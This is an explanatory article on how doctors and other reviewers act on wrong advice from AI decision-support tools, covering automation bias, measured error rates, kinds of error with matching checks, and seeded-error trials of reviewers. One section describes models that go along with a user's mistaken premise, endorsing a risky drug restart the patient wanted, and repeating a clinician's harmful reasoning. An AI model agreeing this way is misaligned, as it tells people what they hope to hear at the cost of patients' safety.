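# Wrong advice from AI decision-support tools, and how usage guidelines and reviewer training try to catch it

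## How people come to act on wrong advice from an AI tool

A decision-support agent is an AI system that gathers information about a case and recommends a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Hospitals use such systems to suggest diagnoses and treatments, and similar tools recommend legal steps, loan decisions and benefit rulings. Organisations rely on the person making the decision to notice when a recommendation is wrong, but experiments and accident reports show that people, including trained professionals, often fail to notice.

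### From warnings to agents

Computers have given doctors advice since the 1970s. MYCIN, an early program from Stanford University, recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It held medical knowledge as rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and it worked backwards from a question to the facts needed to answer it, which a doctor typed in. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the program's makers, recounts that they first planned a smaller program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. They soon realised that a program could not recognise a bad choice of antibiotic without the knowledge to make a good one, so they built an adviser.

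Early decision-support systems used rules, which are easy to inspect but must be written and updated by hand. Later systems learned from data and mostly predicted a risk or a category. Language models can take in a doctor's free-text notes and recommend a treatment with reasons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, trace this history and describe their own system for hospital patients with pneumonia. The system takes the admission note and seven laboratory measures of liver and kidney function, then retrieves the five most similar earlier patients and their treatments. It gives all of this to a language model, along with relevant passages from treatment guidelines and rules written by physicians, and the model proposes a drug and a dose. On 98 patients from a second hospital, the proposed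 drugs overlapped with the choice of two experienced physicians by about 0.86 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

An agent goes further and fetches the information itself. According to Ardic (2026) in *Clinical AI agents*, agents differ from conventional decision support because they plan towards a goal, use tools such as a records search, and adapt each step to the result of the last. Ardic also notes that agents have had little testing in routine care. Doctors who used MYCIN knew the facts because they had typed them in, but a doctor checking an agent's result may first learn the facts from the agent's summary, and will not see what the summary leaves out.

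Tools also differ in how much of an action they carry out themselves. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels, from a system that only supplies information to one that manages care by itself. The middle level, "human-confirmed execution", matters most here. At this level, the system prepares an order that is ready to run, and a person must authorise it for that particular patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also distinguishes drafting an order for approval from placing it. However, a person who disagrees with a prepared order has to write a new one, which is more work than the single click that approval may take.

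### A hospital with 1,000 recommendations a month

Suppose a hospital has an assistant of this middle kind. It makes 1,000 antibiotic recommendations a month, 50 of them are wrong, and a doctor must approve each one before the patient gets the drug. The 5% error rate is a round number for easy arithmetic, and measured rates vary a good deal. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of mostly older models, includes one study of 44 real patients in which 16% of GPT-4's recommendations were potentially harmful, and another of 84 cases in which 13% were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% for human experts.

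Each recommendation involves four parties. The developer built the assistant. The deployer, here the hospital, connected it to the patient records and decided who may use it. The reviewer is the doctor who approves or refuses the recommendation. The person affected is the patient, who may never learn that software proposed the drug. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the doctor as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and warns that this arrangement assumes people will review consistently, which they do not always do. When a doctor decides alone, one identified person answers for the decision, but with an AI system, accountability is diffused across developers, deployers and users, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026).

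### One wrong recommendation, from cause to patient

In one of the 50, a 71-year-old man comes in with pneumonia. Years ago he had a severe reaction to penicillin, and a letter from another hospital mentions it, but nobody copied it into the allergy field of his record. The assistant searches that field, finds nothing, and recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The doctor sees a standard drug for a common illness, with a sensible explanation, and approves it. The pharmacy sends it up and a nurse gives the first dose.

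| Where | Who could have stopped it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Admissions staff | Copying the allergy from the letter into the allergy field |
| The assistant's search | The developer | Making it search letters too, or report an empty field as "allergies unknown" |
| Before launch | The deployer | Trying the assistant on a sample of the hospital's own records |
| Approval | The doctor | Opening the letter, or asking the patient |
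| Dispensing | The pharmacist | Comparing the order with the whole record |
| The bedside | The nurse or the patient | Talking about allergies before the first dose |
| After the dose | The nurse and the doctor | Recognising the reaction, stopping the drug and reporting the case, so that the hospital can look for others |

These chances to catch the error are not independent of each other. An allergy alarm in the hospital's prescribing software would depend on the same empty field, so it would not sound. A pharmacist who looked only at that field would also miss the allergy. Only checks that draw on a different source, in this case the letter or the patient, would work.

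An assistant can also reason wrongly from correct facts. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with patient records, describes a run in which the agent retrieved the relevant records of a 69-year-old woman with a hormone deficiency but mistook her condition for a different form of the disease, based on one blood value. It then recommended a drug that her form does not call for. Confirming that the blood value was real would not have revealed the mistake.

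A similar chain of events happened at a San Francisco hospital, with older software and no AI. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that a nurse gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills when the right dose was one. The error began when someone typed a wrong number into a single field. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, somebody let the order stand each time the software flagged the overdose. A robot then packed the pills. The blog Rough Type quotes a hospital pharmacist's explanation that the hospital had dropped the human check on the robot because the robot was so accurate. The nurse had doubts and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, which confirmed 39 pills. But the barcode could only show that the pills matched the order, which was wrong. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

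### Names for the error

Researchers first studied such cases in aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating routes and detecting faults as well as flying the plane, and the industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error. The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers also created new kinds of error. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised cockpits and described the problem as using automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking. Automation bias now usually means the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong.

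Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, as the doctor does who approves amoxicillin for the allergic man. An omission error is failing to act because the tool did not prompt it. Suppose another patient's kidneys begin to fail on the third day of treatment, and the assistant does not advise lowering the dose. The doctor used to check the kidney results every morning but now waits for the assistant, and so leaves the dose unchanged. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, expected language models to lead infection specialists into both kinds of error, and gave failing to ask about allergies as an example of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of rule-based alerts, had already found both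 kinds with much simpler software.

Omission errors are harder to count. The hospital's 50 wrong recommendations are all advice the assistant gave, so the log records whether each was approved or refused. When the assistant gives no advice about the failing kidneys, there is nothing to approve or refuse, so the log has no record of the error.

A second set of terms comes from research on how people take advice. Psychologists had long studied how a "judge" decides what to do with a suggestion from an "advisor". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers later put an AI system in the advisor's place. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, so it can occur only among the 50 wrong recommendations. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, so it can occur only among the other 950. A doctor underrelies on the assistant if it recommends a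 narrow antibiotic that laboratory results show will work, but the doctor distrusts it and keeps the patient on a broader drug. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm as overreliance.

Good results alone do not show that people rely on a tool in the right way. If a tool gave 1,000 recommendations and 950 were right, a doctor who approved them all unread would also be right 950 times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this as mere compliance, and uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

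Overreliance describes what happened, while automation bias is one possible reason for it. For example, a doctor who follows wrong advice to give amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy may never have learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and might have prescribed it without the assistant. Showing automation bias therefore requires comparing doctors who received the wrong advice with doctors who decided the same cases alone.

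### Why people accept wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that checking a tool's advice takes more effort than accepting it. Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for a person who uses no more thought than a task seems to need. In the example, if a proper check takes five minutes, 1,000 checks take about 83 hours a month and find at most 50 errors, so each error found takes at least 100 minutes of checking. Even a diligent doctor could feel that most of this time is wasted. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report from earlier reviews that people are more likely to trust a tool's output too much when it is harder to verify.

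Trust also grows with every right answer. A doctor who reviews 20 recommendations from a tool that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no errors, and after several such days it becomes reasonable to expect the next recommendation to be right. Better tools can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book about the computerisation of medicine in response to the San Francisco overdose, told GBH that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". Romeo and Conti point out that trust can also collapse, particularly after a tool's first failure. A doctor who has just caught a dangerous mistake may then reject good advice, so the same mechanism helps explain underreliance.

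Time pressure makes both effects worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. These conditions are common on a hospital ward in the evening. AHRQ notes that hospitals often bring in these tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, and that clinicians may review less carefully to get that benefit.

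Shared responsibility can also lead people to act on wrong advice. When several people and machines handle the same order, each person can assume that someone or something else has checked it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both commission and omission errors as an improper transfer of responsibility from the professional to the software. In the San Francisco case, the transfer was partly official because the hospital had removed the pharmacist's check.

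These explanations overlap, and the evidence does not single out one of them. A distinction that Skitka set out to test may be more useful for preventing the errors. Some people act on wrong advice because they never look at the other evidence, while others look, see the conflict and still follow the advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case of the second kind, in which a nurse noticed that the drug on a dispensing cabinet's display did not match the patient's medication record, and trusted the display. Putting the old letter on the screen would help a doctor who had not looked for it, but would do much less for one who had read it and assumed that the assistant had already taken it into account.

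### The two usual remedies

Organisations mostly respond by writing usage guidelines and training reviewers. A guideline sets out what the tool is for, who may use it, what the reviewer must check and who is responsible for the result. In training, reviewers learn how the tool fails or practise on wrong recommendations. In the hospital, a guideline might require the doctor to ask about allergies before approving any penicillin, and a training session might include the case of the 71-year-old man.

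Neither guidelines nor training is certain to work. A rule requiring doctors to check everything does not give them the 83 hours to do it, and a doctor who understands automation bias still gets tired at the end of a shift. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained in AI. Judging either remedy requires knowing how many more of the 50 wrong recommendations doctors stop because of it, how many more of the 950 right ones they refuse, and how much time the extra checking takes from other patients.

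## Kinds of wrong suggestion and the check that catches each

Error rates in tests of real tools range from 3% to 36%, compared with the 5% assumed for the hospital, depending on the tool, the subject and what the testers count as an error. There are also different kinds of error, and a check that catches one can miss another completely.

### How often current tools are wrong

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a test of how much harm medical advice could do. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases. An answer could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important one, and a failure counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A 2026 revision covers 20 recent language models and four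 clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer.

Voting questions make another useful test, because the right answers are public and a mistake can keep someone from voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 15 ordinary questions about each of ten US states. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and reported by NPR in November 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a third test, by Forum AI. For legal research, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an older test of commercial tools that search legal databases.

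| Source | Systems and date | Answers counted | Wrong or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 20 language models and 4 clinical tools, May–June 2026 | 100 medical cases, plus 1,000 variants | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases carried a risk of severe harm |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark, June 2026 | 900 English answers to ordinary voter questions | 29% incomplete, outdated or wrong |
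| Gardner | 7 chatbots, October 2026 | A sample of answers on voting logistics, from a study of 151,872 answers | 13.9% outdated or wrong; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Bloomberg Government | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, May 2026 | Election answers, from over 3,100 questions on many topics | Nearly 36% had a factual error |
| *Commit or Abstain?* | Commercial legal research tools, older versions | Legal research queries | 17% to 33% had false or unsupported content |

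In the medical test, the clinical tools did best. The 2.9% figure is for one called LiSA, according to its maker's own announcement, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026). Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the weakest system was better than no action. The percentages are based on a doctor following the answer exactly and adding nothing, not on counts of injured patients. The grading was also strict, and a step that an answer implied but didn't state often counted as missing.

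A successor, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), uses a panel of language models as graders because physicians cannot rate answers fast enough. It also cites a test of older models, including GPT-4o, in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. A follow-up review found that none of these recommendations had harmed a patient.

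Much of the difference between the voting results comes from what each test counts. More than half of the 29% in the June test were correct answers with something important missing. Only 12% of the June answers were outdated or wrong, close to the 13.9% in October.

Accuracy also varies by product. In the October test, one in three of Claude's answers about voting was outdated or wrong, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied, according to NPR, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

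A newer model is not always more accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports that error rates can also vary a great deal with the type of legal question. A deployer therefore learns little from a published average and needs the error rate for its own version of the tool on its own kind of case.

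### Why fewer errors can be harder to catch

Suppose a new version of the hospital's assistant cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, so that 10 recommendations a month are wrong instead of 50. A doctor who reviews 20 a day now has an 82% chance of seeing no errors on a given day, up from 36%. At five minutes a check, finding an error takes more than eight hours on average. Patients may still be better off, because even if doctors caught half of the 50 errors before and catch none of the 10 now, the number that get through falls from 25 to 10.

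The remaining errors are also likely to be more plausible, since people notice glaring mistakes first and developers can then fix them. In the June voting test, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, which anyone could catch by checking a calendar. Several models told Minnesota voters that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. That was true until 2024, so only someone who knew about the change would question it.

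Experts can also miss plausible errors. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, review a study in which surgeons rated five older language models on 15 difficult heart surgery cases, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable, and only 2.6% the other way. Some of the reasoning had evidently looked sound until they could compare it with the expert answers. The review also covers a study of knee injuries in which AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors.

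There is less direct evidence that errors become more plausible as models improve, and one NOHARM result suggests the opposite. Omissions, which are hard to see, made up a larger share of severe errors in the weaker systems than in the stronger ones. A larger share of a better tool's errors may therefore be visible on the screen. Either way, if only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer will struggle to stay suspicious of all of them. A few specific checks are easier to keep up, and the right check depends on the kind of error.

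### Invented facts and sources

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race that was not on the ballot. The invented race looks right because it appears in the same list and format as the real ones, and because Missouri does elect senators and many voters do not remember in which years.

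The easiest check is to look the item up in an official list, in this case the state's list of candidates. Following the chatbot's link may not be enough, because Schaul and Duncan found that errors often came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

A subtler version of this fault is a real source that does not support the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis, two legal databases, whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools may give a reasonable answer and cite a case that does not contain the principle. The reviewer has to read the relevant passage to catch this, because confirming that the case exists would not reveal the error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that the authority must apply in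 the right jurisdiction and on the right date.

### Outdated or missing input

Arizona gives voters a few days to fix a mail ballot if officials cannot verify the signature. In the June voting test, five of the six chatbots put the deadline at five business days after Election Day. That used to be the rule, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. The deadline in November 2026 was therefore Sunday the 8th, but a voter who trusted one of those five chatbots would have thought it was Tuesday the 10th.

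Such an answer gives a precise deadline that matches older pages about Arizona law. Rereading it does not reveal the error, because the reasoning is sound and only the input is out of date. The easiest check is to find the date of the source and look up whether the rule has changed since then.

Missing input causes the same problem. Amoxicillin was a sensible choice for the 71-year-old man based on his record, which omitted his penicillin allergy. The reviewer should pick the one or two facts that would reverse the decision, such as an allergy or poor kidney function, and confirm them from a second source. Asking the patient is often the quickest way.

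### A missing step

Mail ballots in Utah have a field for a four-digit identification number. Voters are supposed to fill it in, but if they forget, officials can still verify the ballot by its signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those explained what happens without them. The models could usually supply the information, but most answers to the broader questions left it out.

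An answer that leaves out something important can look right because every sentence in it can be true. Reading it more carefully may not reveal the omission. The easiest check is for the reviewer to write a short list, before seeing the advice, of what any answer of this kind must cover. For an antibiotic, the list might include allergies, kidney function, other drugs and the length of treatment. If an item is missing from the advice, the reviewer can ask about it directly, as the Utah result suggests.

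Omissions deserve the most attention in medicine. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, although many concerned counselling and follow-up. In the Kenyan clinics, nearly a third of the harmful recommendations failed to mention a critical possible diagnosis. Outside medicine, States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, found that answers were still incomplete and inconsistent even as accuracy improved.

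### Agreement with a mistaken premise

One NOHARM case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue, and the question was whether she could. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose because the guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, accepted that she had no alternatives and called a cautious restart reasonable given her wishes. It listed drugs to give beforehand, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. These precautions would make the plan look safe to a doctor who hoped to continue.

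Doctors can also mislead a model with their own reasoning. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers added a clinician's mistaken reasoning to medical cases and found that models repeated harmful next steps from it, some more than others. Running a case several times and keeping only the steps that most runs agreed on reduced the problem in all 21 models, and would have removed every potentially fatal step in 10 of them.

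The easiest check for a reviewer is to ask again in a new session, giving only the facts of the case and leaving out any suspected diagnosis or hoped-for answer. If the advice changes, the original advice depended on what the reviewer left out.

Models are much better at resisting well-known falsehoods. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots leading questions based on false or misleading election claims, the chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. Journalists had already debunked many of those claims, but a doctor's mistake about a particular patient has no published correction. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts a similar problem for people without a lawyer, whose misunderstanding of the law can become the basis of the model's answer.

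### Use outside the tested cases

A tool can do well on the cases its deployer tried and badly on others. In the June voting test, 77% of English answers about Minnesota were accurate and complete, but only 50% of Spanish answers were. Across all ten states, the figures were 71% for English and 55% for Spanish. An organisation that had tested its chatbot only in English would have expected its Spanish answers to be just as good.

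The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones and usually had the main facts right, but they more often left out exceptions and deadlines. Someone reading only the Spanish answer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The easiest check is to compare the case, before reading the advice, with a written list of the languages, patients and tasks on which the deployer tested the tool. If the case is not on the list, the reviewer should decide it without the tool.

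The hospital in the example would face this problem if it relied on NOHARM, whose cases came from outpatient care. Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for hospital inpatients. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

### Unsupported certainty

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar tested how a single striking detail affects a diagnosis. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days, most probably from a common respiratory infection. A second version adds that he recently returned from Nigeria, which suggests malaria, though the researchers still judged it less likely than an ordinary infection. Across 21 such cases, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the diagnosis suggested by the added detail 59.4% of the time, compared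 with 27.8% for clinicians and medical students.

The test made the models choose one of four diagnoses with their reasoning modes switched off, so the rate may be different in normal use. A doctor would be right to test this man for malaria. But if the tool presents malaria as the answer and the trip to Nigeria as the reason, the explanation looks insightful, and a hurried doctor might stop considering other diagnoses.

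The models' answers also depended heavily on the instructions. Across all 100 cases, the three models chose the striking diagnosis 25.6% of the time when told to favour common causes, and 73.5% when told to look out for rare and serious ones. One simple check is to ask twice, once with each emphasis. If the two answers differ, the known facts are not enough to settle the diagnosis and the patient needs a further test. Matching answers are less conclusive, since both could be wrong.

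The same fault appears outside medicine when a rule has conditions. The chatbots often gave a simple answer to the complicated question of whether an Ohio voter who had missed the change-of-address deadline could still vote. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong.

### An early mistake in an agent's work

An agent takes many steps before it recommends anything, and each step can go wrong. Dinc and Ardic argue in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that failures often come from how an agent carries out the work, for example by using the wrong tool, stopping too early or not reporting that something was unclear. In the PhysicianBench run described earlier, one such mistake, a misread blood value, led to the wrong drug.

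A reviewer who saw only the end of such a run would find a diagnosis and a drug that fit together because both rest on the same mistake, and nothing in the summary would contradict it. Summaries can also present missing information as a finding. If the hospital's assistant searches an empty allergy field and writes "no known allergies", the doctor cannot tell that nobody asked the patient.

Reading the agent's whole log would take too long for most recommendations. A reviewer can save time by picking the finding the recommendation most depends on, opening the original record and deciding whether it supports the agent's conclusion.

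### The checks side by side

| Fault | What the reviewer sees | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or source | An item in the same format as the real ones, or a real citation | Look the item up in an official list; read the cited passage |
| Outdated or missing input | Sound reasoning from a precise but old rule, or from a record with a gap | Check the date of the source; confirm the one or two decisive facts elsewhere |
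| Missing step | A fluent answer in which every sentence is true | Compare it with a list written beforehand; ask directly about anything missing |
| Agreement with a mistaken premise | A careful plan that supports what the user already thought | Ask again in a new session, with only the facts |
| Use outside the tested cases | An answer that looks as complete as any other | Compare the case with the list of tested languages, patients and tasks |
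| Unsupported certainty | One firm answer, tied to a striking detail | Ask twice with opposite emphasis and see whether the answer changes |
| Early mistake by an agent | A tidy summary in which everything fits | Open the original record behind the most important finding and judge whether it supports the conclusion |

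## Measuring whether reviewers catch wrong advice

A hospital cannot tell from its approval log whether doctors are catching the assistant's mistakes. Suppose they refuse 50 of its 1,000 recommendations in a month. They may have refused exactly the 50 wrong ones, or refused 50 right ones and approved every error. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject, is 5% in both cases. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. The surest way to know is to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, and record which reviewers notice them.

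### How a seeded-error trial works

A hospital that wanted to test its doctors could proceed like this:

1. Experts choose cases with a clear right answer. Most trials use vignettes, which are short written cases, so that every doctor sees the same patients and no real patient is at risk.
2. The testers prepare the tool's advice for each case and replace some of it with wrong advice. The errors have to matter, and a competent reviewer has to be able to find them. The registry entry for one trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes its errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.
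3. A computer assigns the doctors to groups at random. One group gets the advice with the errors, and another gets the same cases with right advice or with none.
4. Each doctor works through the cases in random order, so that nobody can guess from a pattern where the errors are.
5. Graders score the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in.

The comparison group in the third step determines what the result means. If one group gets wrong advice and the other gets none, the difference between them is the harm from wrong advice. If the other group gets right advice, the difference also includes the benefit of right advice, which the first group didn't get.

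A 2023 trial with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states measured both the benefit of a standard AI model and the harm of a biased one. According to the patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail, and some of the AI predictions they saw were systematically biased. The trade magazine McKnight's Senior Living reports that the 457 clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. A trial that compared only the two models would have found a 14.2-point gap but could not have shown how much of it was harm from the biased model.

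Testers must also decide how much of the advice should be wrong. Suppose 40 doctors each review 20 cases. If 5% of the advice is wrong, as in the hospital's daily work, each doctor sees one error and the whole trial has 40. A measured catch rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If 30% is wrong, the trial has 240 errors and the margin shrinks to about 6 points, or slightly more because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. Most testers therefore plant far more errors than a good tool makes. But doctors who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and catch more than they would on the ward.

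### Catch rate and false override rate

Two rates summarise how well reviewers did:

Catch rate = wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or correct ÷ all wrong recommendations

False override rate = right recommendations that reviewers reject ÷ all right recommendations

If the hospital's doctors reject 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of the 950 right ones, their catch rate is 60% and their false override rate is 2%. They rely too much on the tool in the other 40% of the wrong cases. Neither rate is enough by itself. For example, a doctor who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate.

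Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as catching wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, gave wrong AI risk estimates to residents, who are doctors still training in their specialty. The residents first put each image into a standard risk category and then decided how to manage the patient's care. In 19.4% of the cases where they had picked the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A test that scored only the category would have counted these cases as catches, so it is better to score the decision that reaches the patient.

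### Deciding twice

A low catch rate does not show that the advice changed anyone's mind, because some reviewers would have made the same mistake alone. One way to check is to have reviewers decide both before and after they see the advice.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that sorts the results into four outcomes:

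| First answer | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of underreliance |

Overreliance has a narrower meaning here than usual. It covers only the cases in which the reviewer had the right answer and gave it up, so it leaves out the reviewer who was wrong from the start. Two formulas turn the four outcomes into a measure of appropriate reliance:

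Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

The first is the share of initially right answers that reviewers keep after receiving wrong advice. The second is the share of initially wrong answers that they correct after receiving right advice. Reviewers who always knew when to follow the tool would score 1 on both.

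Suppose the hospital's doctors decide 100 cases in this way, and the assistant is wrong in 30 of them.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | All kept |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 20 | 15 changed, 5 kept |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 20 | 12 kept, 8 changed |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | All kept |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. Overreliance is 8/20, or 40%, in the narrow sense, and 60% in the usual sense, because reviewers accepted 18 of the 30 wrong recommendations. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check which of these measures each one reports.

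Accuracy alone would not show most of this. The doctors were right in 70 cases before they saw the advice and in 77 afterwards, so the tool helped overall, but it also led them to abandon eight right answers. A doctor who accepted all the advice would have been right 70 times, and so would one who ignored it. The two formulas distinguish these two doctors, since the first scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and the second scores the reverse.

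The scheme does not show how the advice affected doctors in the 60 cases where it matched their first answer. A doctor who keeps an answer after seeing the same answer on the screen may have checked it again, ignored the screen, or stopped thinking because the tool seemed to confirm it, and the record looks the same each time. In ten of these cases the patient gets the wrong drug, and the advice may have done harm by ending the doctor's doubts, or it may have made no difference. To find out, testers would need another group of doctors who decide twice without seeing any advice. If those doctors corrected some of their mistakes on the second look and the doctors with the tool did not, the tool would be the likely reason.

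*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applies the formulas to 736 answers from 46 physicians. With a language model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Relative AI reliance was 77% when the advice came with a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't, while relative self-reliance was 35% with a citation and 92% without. Physicians were more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice when it had a citation, which helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The answers with and without citations came from different questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

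Deciding first may also make people think harder. On a ward, the doctor usually sees the recommendation before forming an opinion, so a decide-first trial may overstate how well reviewers catch wrong advice. This matters for much of the research, because 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used a design with several steps. Twenty also tested novices instead of people who knew the subject. The review also found that researchers have not agreed on one set of measures.

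### A trial with 44 AI-trained physicians

The trial mentioned earlier, in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI, used seeded errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

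Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ordinary medical sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the 44 physicians saw the recommendations as the model wrote them, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

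The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. Physicians named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Each part earned points, and the total became a percentage. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
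|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they are larger than the 11.6 and 14.4 points that simple subtraction gives. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in 10,000 such trials.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six vignettes, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The standard deviation was 19.7 points with error-free advice and 30.5 points with the errors, which is consistent with some answers getting much worse while others stayed as good as before. If the physicians who never consulted the model also lost nothing, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points.

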